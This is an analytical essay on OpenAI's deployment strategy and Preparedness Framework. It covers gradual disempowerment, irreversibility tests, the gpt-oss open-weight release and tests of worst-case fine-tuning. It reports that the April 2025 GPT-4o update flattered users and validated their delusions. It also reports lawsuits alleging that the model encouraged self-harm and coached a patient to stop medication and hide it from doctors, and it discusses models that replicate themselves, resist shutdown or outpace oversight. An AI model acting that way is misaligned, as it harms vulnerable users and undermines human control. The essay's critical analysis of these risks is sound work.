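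Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the statement "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observed that learning from products suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Mowshowitz thought that iterative deployment was primarily a business decision that, for the time being, also happened to be justified on safety grounds. The argument for it may be correct even though it is convenient for OpenAI, but commercial interest becomes a problem when business and safety no longer favour the same decision. A company that earns money from each release will be slow to notice that a release no longer makes the next one safer.

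### What a release does to rivals

OpenAI said that how people judged ChatGPT's release depended on whether they expected progress to be continuous. Mowshowitz thought this overlooked most of the release's effects. He described ChatGPT as a "starting gun" that greatly increased AI use, interest and spending, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Releasing a model may also help competitors imitate it, and routinely releasing models as soon as they are ready affects what other companies do. These effects don't depend on whether capabilities grow smoothly, so someone could accept the continuity claim and still think that ChatGPT made the world less safe.

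OpenAI had recently felt such an effect itself, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that matched o1 on several benchmarks. Altman admitted that OpenAI's lead had shrunk and, TechCrunch reported, said it would "pull up some releases" in response. In April, OpenAI was willing to consider releasing a riskier model if a rival had already done so, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

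A defender of ChatGPT's release can reply that competitors were building chatbots anyway. If ChatGPT brought the boom forward by six months, OpenAI is responsible only for those six months. The release also gave the public and governments an early look at the technology, which may have led them to take its dangers more seriously. Mowshowitz himself left open whether the net effect was good. The size of the effect will probably remain uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT.

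In principle, a developer could also learn from its effects on rivals. If it noticed that competitors cut their testing after a launch, it might publicise the next launch less or seek an agreement with them. But it would have to treat acceleration as one of the failures it was looking for, and in 2025 OpenAI no longer listed it as one.

### From small steps to permanent losses

Continuous progress, in which each AI system differs only slightly from the last, does not guarantee that people can undo what a system has changed. Small steps make it easier to stop partway, but they can still add up to a change that nobody can reverse.

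Suppose that every year a country's institutions hand AI a tenth of the decisions people still make, and that people can reverse this policy only while they make most of the decisions. After six years they make 53 per cent of them, and after seven years 48 per cent. They lose the ability to reverse the policy in the seventh year, even though that year's change is slightly smaller than the previous year's. Real power does not have such a clear threshold, so the point of no return is harder to recognise.

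*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something like this could happen to humanity as a whole, even without a sudden jump in capabilities or an AI that seeks power. It observes that economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on human work and thought. Someone can buy a coffee, for example, because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer has earned money by doing something useful. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

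If AI does most of the work more cheaply, this dependence disappears. Companies that keep people in charge would lose business to companies that do not. Students and employers would stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make replacing people even more attractive. States that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to use politics to protect their economic position.

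In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain wealthy, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy does. Rapid growth in output might hide this loss. In the more extreme outcome, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible" and might even end in extinction. They think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

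This argument is a particular problem for iterative deployment because there may be no failure to learn from. Developers monitor their models for fraud, dangerous answers and disobedience, but in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, every model might do exactly what its customer wants and leave that customer better off. Rolling back one company's model would not help much either, because its customers could switch to a competitor's.

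OpenAI's category of societal disruption could cover such a loss, but its examples were inequality, social tension, changing values and authoritarian advantage. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI chose examples in which humans still run society and the main danger is that the wrong humans come out ahead. He wanted OpenAI to add the gradual handover of authority to AI as a separate risk. OpenAI listed human control among its core principles, but most of its proposals under that heading were about supervising AI systems, which does little to make businesses and governments keep needing people.

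### How strong the case for gradual disempowerment is

People might notice the change and stop it while they still can. Governments have overridden competitive pressure before, for example by banning child labour. Kulveit and colleagues answer that pressure in one area would weaken resistance in the others, and that even bad governments in the past depended on their people. This makes the danger plausible but does not show that resistance would fail. Voters and legislators still hold a great deal of power at the start of the process, and Kulveit and colleagues do not say when that power would be gone.

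Redistribution might help with part of the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path on which AI displaces workers who cannot then afford to live, and recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. This would prevent the poverty, but state payments do not give people the bargaining power that workers have. The same paper describes the loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In that version, gradual causes have a sudden result, so a long run of manageable problems would be poor evidence that the next one will be manageable.

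*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Kasirzadeh. It identifies another vulnerable assumption in both, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If progress stalled before AI could do most valuable work, employers and states would still need people, who would therefore keep some leverage. OpenAI can't easily use this reply because it predicts a continuous series of increasingly useful systems leading to AGI and beyond.

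The case for gradual disempowerment shows that continuous progress doesn't guarantee reversibility, because there is at least one coherent path from small steps to a permanent loss. It doesn't establish that such a loss is likely. To rule out that path, a developer would need evidence about laws, markets and political power, which it cannot get by measuring its models.

In a February 2025 essay, a month before OpenAI's statement, Altman wrote that technological progress tends to improve health and prosperity "on average and over the long-term", but that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) reports that he suggested "strange-sounding ideas" for spreading the gains, such as giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power for using AI.

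Such a budget might protect people's influence better than cash because they could use the AI for their own purposes, but only if they had a secure right to the budget. If a company or government could cancel it, people would depend on that institution without having much to offer in return, which is close to the position that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Altman's optimism about averages also doesn't account for people whose own losses are permanent. Someone killed by a technology doesn't benefit from the decades of improvement in average health that may follow.

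## April to August 2025: Irreversibility as a test in OpenAI's risk rules

On 15 April 2025, about six weeks after its statement on continuous progress, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. The new rules made the permanence of a harm part of a test for choosing which dangers to assess before each major release. In March, OpenAI had mentioned permanence only when describing the largest harms.

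### What changed from the first version

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered four categories of capability: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing one only if that rating was high or lower.

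Version 2 has two thresholds instead of four levels. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. In April 2025 the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, and its rule was to halt development of any Critical model until it had. At that level, OpenAI would no longer rely on releasing a model to learn how to make it safe.

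Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, which makes the change sound larger than it was. The beta's limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so under both versions OpenAI could release a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough. The main difference is how OpenAI judges the safeguards. Under the beta, it repeated its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. It now asks for separate evidence that each safeguard works.

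### The five criteria

The beta described its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe that OpenAI could reasonably envision. Version 2 has explicit criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability, which means that it tests for it before each major release and prepares safeguards, if the capability creates a risk that is:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
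2. **Measurable:** OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost and with the same skills, using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or those harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

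OpenAI credits Meta, which had used a similar test earlier, with informing the list.

"Irremediable" describes an outcome that leads to harm, rather than a permanent injury. Suppose an engineered virus has started to spread but has not yet killed anyone. If no vaccine or quarantine can stop it, deaths are inevitable and the outcome is irremediable. If a good vaccine is available, the outcome is remediable, even though some people may die before they receive it. An outcome can also meet the fifth criterion without being permanent. A cyberattack that does $300 billion of damage in an afternoon qualifies because it is instantaneous, even if engineers can rebuild everything within a year.

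A risk must meet all five criteria, and permanence is neither necessary nor sufficient. One user's death is permanent, but the severity threshold is thousands of times higher. The framework therefore excludes such a death, however likely it is.

The table below applies OpenAI's definitions to some harms from earlier sections. The judgements are not OpenAI's own.

| Harm | Severe? | Instantaneous or irremediable? | Likely result |
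|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills thousands | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
| A chatbot contributes to one user's death | No | Yes | Excluded |
| A benefits office can no longer work without AI | Probably not | No, because it can retrain staff at great expense | Excluded |
| People gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state | Only if many also die or the economy shrinks | Possibly irremediable | Excluded, since nobody can yet measure it reliably |

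The last case shows how much OpenAI's definition of severity leaves out by counting only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If people grew richer while losing any real say over their society, as in the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, that loss might be total and permanent and still not count as severe.

The criteria are less clear about small harms that add up. OpenAI does not say that the thousands of victims must be harmed in a single event. If a product had 500 million users and contributed to grave injury in one of every 100,000, it would contribute to 5,000 such injuries, which looks severe. But the injuries would happen over months, and the company could act after the first cases, so the total would be neither instantaneous nor inevitable.

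This is the best rationale for the fifth criterion because it separates the harms that iterative deployment can handle from those that arrive all at once or become unstoppable, which a developer has to prepare for in advance. But it draws this distinction from the developer's point of view, and the fact that the total harm was preventable makes no difference to the people injured before the company noticed the pattern.

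### When nobody can measure the danger

OpenAI assigns some dangers that do not meet the criteria to "Research Categories", where it studies the threat and tries to develop better tests. One is autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive on its own, copy itself, gain resources and resist shutdown. In the beta, OpenAI included a form of this ability in its critical level for autonomy because controlling such a model "would be very difficult". In version 2 it moved the ability to a Research Category, saying that its understanding of the threat was not mature enough. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this group, partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

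Both decisions follow from the rules, since a threshold that nobody can measure will not trigger anything. But whether researchers can test for a danger does not determine whether the damage can be undone. A model that spreads copies of itself is among the clearest examples of a mistake a developer cannot reverse, and a lack of good tests is a reason for more caution about it. OpenAI did keep some protection by requiring that, if a model reaches the High or Critical threshold in a tracked category, its safeguards also withstand any ability or tendency researchers have found in the model to undermine them.

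### OpenAI's answer on lesser harms

In a footnote, OpenAI says that it set its severity bar high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider set of safeguards addresses many harms below the bar. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, similarly said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the framework is for catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

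OpenAI addressed some risks outside the framework through usage policies, by training its models to refuse some requests, and by monitoring its products for abuse. In the same document, it said it was studying its models' "relational capabilities", including their effects on users' emotional well-being.

But the rules guarantee some steps only for tracked dangers. OpenAI tests for these dangers before release, reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards to its internal Safety Advisory Group, and publishes the results. Most importantly, reaching a tracked capability's threshold can delay a release. If a team studying emotional well-being found something alarming, the framework would not require OpenAI to hold the model back.

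### Persuasion leaves the framework

The beta rated persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders. A model rated medium could write text as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece. One rated high could match someone able to change a country's direction, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI wrote that a critical model would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". By April 2025, according to Axios, OpenAI's recent models had reached medium.

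Version 2 removed the persuasion category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that persuasion does not fit the criteria and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

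OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion might be hard to measure. An anonymous AI safety researcher unconnected with OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, because testing for it before release is difficult and the risk is less clear-cut than a weapons attack. Persuasion might also fail the severity test, because a stolen election is not in itself a death or a financial loss. It may fail the fifth criterion too, since opinions change slowly and people can change them back.

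None of these reasons shows that the damage is reversible. If OpenAI discovers after an election that someone used its model to swing the result, it can close the accounts but not rerun the vote. The winner may govern for years and appoint judges who serve for decades.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society but thought this did not excuse OpenAI. He pointed to the beta framework's description of critical persuasion, in which a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their interest. It is hard to see how such a model, if it existed, would not be a severe danger. He also reported that OpenAI's o3 model had assessed the company's argument as coherent but strategically unconvincing, and had recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category. That would have been a sensible compromise,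 because OpenAI gave autonomous replication that status without a mature test for it.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, raised a problem with the severity bar itself. She told Fortune that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children", people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. A conversation that leads one child to self-harm could never meet the bar, even if OpenAI could measure the risk perfectly.

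### Self-improvement enters it

In the same revision, OpenAI made AI self-improvement its own tracked category, separate from the beta's broader category of model autonomy. It justified this by citing a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk" that AI capabilities could accelerate so quickly that people would struggle to follow them, with severe, hard-to-predict consequences.

A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI as much as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either from a research agent that outperforms human scientists or from several months in which improvements comparable to the step from its o1 model to o3 took a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for example four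 weeks.

Faster AI development endangers human control by leaving safety teams less time to study each model. If a generation of models takes 20 weeks, a team has 20 weeks to study each one before the next is ready, but at the Critical threshold it has only four. OpenAI warns that its oversight might then fail to identify new risks, including risks to human control of the AI system itself. Mistakes might become irremediable because people no longer understood the system well enough to correct it, or because the system prevented them from doing so.

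This makes the second sign of Critical capability a poor warning. By the time OpenAI had three months of evidence, it would already have gone through about three generations of models at the higher speed. The company evidently recognized this difference in timing, since it lists the superhuman research agent as a leading indicator and the acceleration as a lagging one. For a danger that may be irremediable, only the leading indicator comes early enough to be much use.

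OpenAI's treatment of the two categories can be defended on two grounds. Although both decisions rested on speculation, since nobody had seen either runaway self-improvement or superhuman persuasion, OpenAI can measure how much its models speed up its own research and has no comparable record of how much they change people's minds. Self-improvement also threatens the process of correction. But powerful persuasion might do so too, by influencing the people who decide whether to correct or shut down an AI system, and this weakens the defence.

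### Harms that have never happened

In a footnote to version 2, OpenAI writes that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks. But it concedes that for new risks of severe harm, it may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

The concession in this footnote applies to every danger OpenAI tracks, because a danger must be net new to be tracked, and the company says experience may be insufficient for dangers of that kind. For AI-assisted biological weapons, major cyberattacks and runaway self-improvement, OpenAI relies on predicting how the harm could happen, testing whether a model is capable of it, and building safeguards before the first case. It still learns some things from earlier releases, such as how often users get past its refusals and how quickly staff can respond, but it does not propose to wait for an attack to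 learn how dangerous a model is.

By April 2025, OpenAI had therefore limited iterative deployment in its own rules. The March statement's slogan that deployment helps safety is best read as a claim about harms that are familiar or small enough to survive, while the framework covers all other harms.

How much the rules protect against severe harm depends on how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The rules require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but set no numerical limit. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits version 2 with clearer thinking than the beta, and with taking seriously the risk that a misaligned model does damage while in use inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally does not specify a level of assurance. That level matters a great deal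 when a single failure cannot be remedied. A 1 per cent chance of failure each year means an almost 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in ten years, compared with about 1 per cent if the annual chance is 0.1 per cent. Either annual risk might count as sufficiently minimized under OpenAI's wording.

### If a rival has weaker safeguards

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to change its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protection. OpenAI reasons that its own precautions do less good once anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. It must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It may then adjust its requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

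These conditions make the clause much narrower than a promise to match whatever competitors do. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, nonetheless told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure drives OpenAI's decisions rather than safety.

Most of the protection comes from the condition on overall risk. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99 out of 100 dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they blocked only 60, it would still be more protective than the rival, but 40 dangerous requests would succeed instead of one. The condition on overall risk ought to forbid this, but OpenAI does not define what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, so it is unclear whether it would.

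The clause also doesn't distinguish between reversible and irreversible releases by a rival. A rival that runs its model on its own servers can later fix or withdraw it, which would lower the world's baseline risk again, but if the rival has published the weights, the higher baseline is permanent. OpenAI would have a much better reason to loosen its own rules in the second case. In the first, the danger from the rival's model might be temporary, while any irreversible harm that followed from the looser rules would remain. The clause doesn't commit OpenAI to tightening its safeguards again if the rival improved.

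### What the framework obliges OpenAI to do

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic criticism. It compares version 2 with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. It then classifies how strongly version 2 pushes OpenAI towards each safety practice, using the ratings "allows" (the weakest), "encourages", "requests" and "demands" (the strongest).

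They found that the framework requests evaluation of some risks in three of the 24 categories, and research without systematic evaluation in three more. It merely allows OpenAI to assess the other 18, which include fraud and targeted manipulation, overreliance on AI, loss of human agency, and concentration of power. Several of these harms could become very hard to reverse even if no single dramatic event occurs.

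Coggins and colleagues also concluded that the framework demands no evaluation at all. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the advisory group, decides its resources and can reject its recommendations or act without them. This account of who holds power is useful, but the conclusion follows partly from the method, because they stress that the framework is only a PDF file, and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. They could also have given more weight to the board, which can reverse a decision by the company's leaders. Their finding about scope is more informative, because OpenAI could have chosen a broader list even in a voluntary document.

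Counting the categories doesn't show that the list is wrong. OpenAI could reasonably reply that treating environmental harm, unequal performance and bioterrorism alike would give too little attention to bioterrorism. But some dangers are neither catastrophic enough for this framework nor ordinary enough for a usage policy to catch. Andrew Maynard, a scholar of risk at Arizona State University, uses the term "orphan risks" for dangers that organisations tend to neglect because they are hard to quantify and do not fit the usual ways of managing risk. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a plausible example. It can do lasting damage to a user who has broken no rule, and neither a team that looks for misuse nor one that tests for weapons would have reason to check for it.

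Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised a narrower change. He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to look for the worst case by testing versions specially trained for misuse. In version 2, OpenAI says it will tailor such training to the access users will have, and gives the release of weights as an example of when to do it. Adler's criticism therefore applies mainly to models that OpenAI keeps on its servers. He was also glad that OpenAI had updated the framework at all, which he said "wasn't strictly required".

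Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, similarly welcomed the openness but worried that companies were giving risks lower priority just as AI systems were getting closer to posing them. She also objected to relying on the word "frontier". The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model.

### A lower bar set by law

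OpenAI (2026) announced a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
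|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Thousands dead or gravely injured | More than 50 deaths |
| Financial harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion |
| Must the harm come from one incident? | Not stated | Yes, for these thresholds |
| Test of permanence | Instantaneous or irremediable | None |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | Included, but without risk tiers |

The lower threshold covers disasters that the older framework would miss, such as a chemical attack that kills 200 people. It does little to cover harms scattered among many users. If 60 people died after 60 separate conversations with a chatbot, each incident would have killed only one person. For such cases, the legal threshold is harder to meet than the Preparedness Framework's, which leaves open whether separate deaths can be counted together.

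The new document also leaves out whether a harm would be permanent. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers how large and likely the harm is and how well its safeguards work. A billion-dollar loss that insurance could cover would appear to count the same as one that nobody could compensate for.

Manipulation returned as one of four categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. But OpenAI has set no capability levels for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The law changed where OpenAI lists the danger more than how OpenAI handles it. However, OpenAI has committed to assessing and documenting the risk, so a regulator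 could now at least ask what the company has learned.

In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but apparently it did not. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. But by 1 September OpenAI had rated a model Critical under the existing framework, as its *Path to Astra* records. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on rules to codify its new practices for training.

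### gpt-oss, a release that OpenAI could not recall

Four months after publishing version 2, OpenAI applied it to a release it could not undo. On 5 August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger could run on a single data-centre chip and the smaller on a good laptop. Altman had said in January he thought OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" about open-source AI.

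In July, Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss for further safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". He added that this was new for OpenAI, although the company had faced the same problem with GPT-2 six years earlier. In the documentation for gpt-oss, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals or make them more harmful, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

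OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists three ways to argue that malicious users will not cause severe harm with a dangerous model: the model reliably refuses to help them, the company catches them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights rules out the last two, and retraining can remove the model's refusals. The only convincing argument left is that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, even when a skilled attacker uses it.

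OpenAI's researchers tested this before the release in a study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as a well-equipped attacker would and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on relevant tasks and let it browse the web. For hacking, they had it practise on security challenges in a simulated environment. They then compared the altered model with other open-weight models and with o3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers.

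The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which was below the High threshold in both areas. In biology, the altered model was slightly better than existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance what such models could do. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability even after this training, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

This was a better method than waiting to see what attackers would do, because the researchers obtained the most important evidence before the irreversible step, with more computing power and expertise than most attackers have. Outside experts also reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, but it published both sizes of gpt-oss on the same day, so its whole case for safety rested on tests rather than on experience with a smaller version.

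Those tests measured what the researchers could get the model to do in the summer of 2025. Version 2 of the framework treats the result of any single attempt to find a model's full abilities as a lower bound, because people keep inventing better ways to use models. For a hosted model, OpenAI can repeat the test a year later and restrict access if the result has changed. It can repeat the test on gpt-oss too, but it can only warn people if the result is bad. An open-weight release therefore needs a wider margin of safety than a hosted one. Because gpt-oss fell short of o3, it had some margin, though OpenAI could not know how long that would last.

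The comparison with other open-weight models has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparisons between versions of GPT-2, because each published model permanently raises the baseline for the next. If every new model is only 5 per cent more capable than the best one already available, the fifteenth will be about twice as capable as the starting point.

The study also addressed only catastrophic misuse. Someone might remove the model's refusals and use it to defraud pensioners or harass a former partner for months. The victims could suffer permanent losses that fall far below the framework's severity threshold. OpenAI can say that its other safeguards deal with such cases on ChatGPT, where it can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it could do neither once gpt-oss was running on other people's computers.

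## 2025 to 2026: Deaths and lasting harm among ChatGPT users

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, so the company can replace a faulty version for every user at once. It did so in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively agreeable, or sycophantic. The faulty version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

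### The April 2025 update

OpenAI shapes a chat model by having it write answers, scoring them on several measures, and adjusting the model to favour answers that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main score that limited sycophancy.

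Before the launch, the update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. It launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' doubts, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

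User ratings are a poor way to find harm that affects very few people. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in a trial of 10,000. If the update had reinforced delusions in all seven and pleased everyone else, its average rating would have gone up, and even the seven might have given it a thumbs-up.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. There were soon widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

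OpenAI learned from this release about as well as a developer could hope. It found the fault within days, removed it and published a frank explanation. But the rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice, and OpenAI did not mention such people in its explanation. The rollback also restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and several of the people who later sued OpenAI argued that GPT-4o had been dangerous from the start.

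### The lawsuits

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before the faulty update, so the update cannot have contributed. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports his parents' allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI intentionally weakened its self-harm safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. Their legal claims include defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

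Seven more lawsuits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. In an October 2026 lawsuit, her parents allege that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her medication and urged her to hide this from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that, according to the complaint, the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. That finding does not establish what part ChatGPT played. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it had since discontinued. It withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app the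 day after she died, more than nine months after it rolled back a sycophantic update to the model.

Some of the victims never used ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, alleges that the chatbot intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself. In February 2026, an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school.

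In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI has admitted that its systems flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and that it closed the account without telling the police. It said the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk. It also acknowledged that she had opened a second account. In April 2026 Altman expressed regret that nobody had alerted the authorities, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part, according to WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

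Unlike in the sycophancy episode, monitoring found the danger in time, but the response failed. Closing the account rolled back one user's access, but she regained it by opening another.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of the cases into one proceeding (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In July plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Florida sued in June and eight other states in October.

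No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, and the rulings so far are procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over the Connecticut killing continue alongside a similar one in state court, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports. On 3 December another federal judge refused OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations sealed, except for a name and passages that could help someone make weapons. In three cases over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). That defence could end some suits before a court considers causation.

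### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT. The company wrote detailed descriptions of the warning signs, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. It also reported how much a new version of GPT-5, by then the default model, had improved. The Decoder calculated the number of people showing these signs, assuming 800 million weekly users.

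| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People per week | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in substandard answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in substandard answers to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
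| Acceptable answers in hard automated tests, August's GPT-5 and the new version | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

(The improvements in the middle column cover self-harm as well as suicide.)

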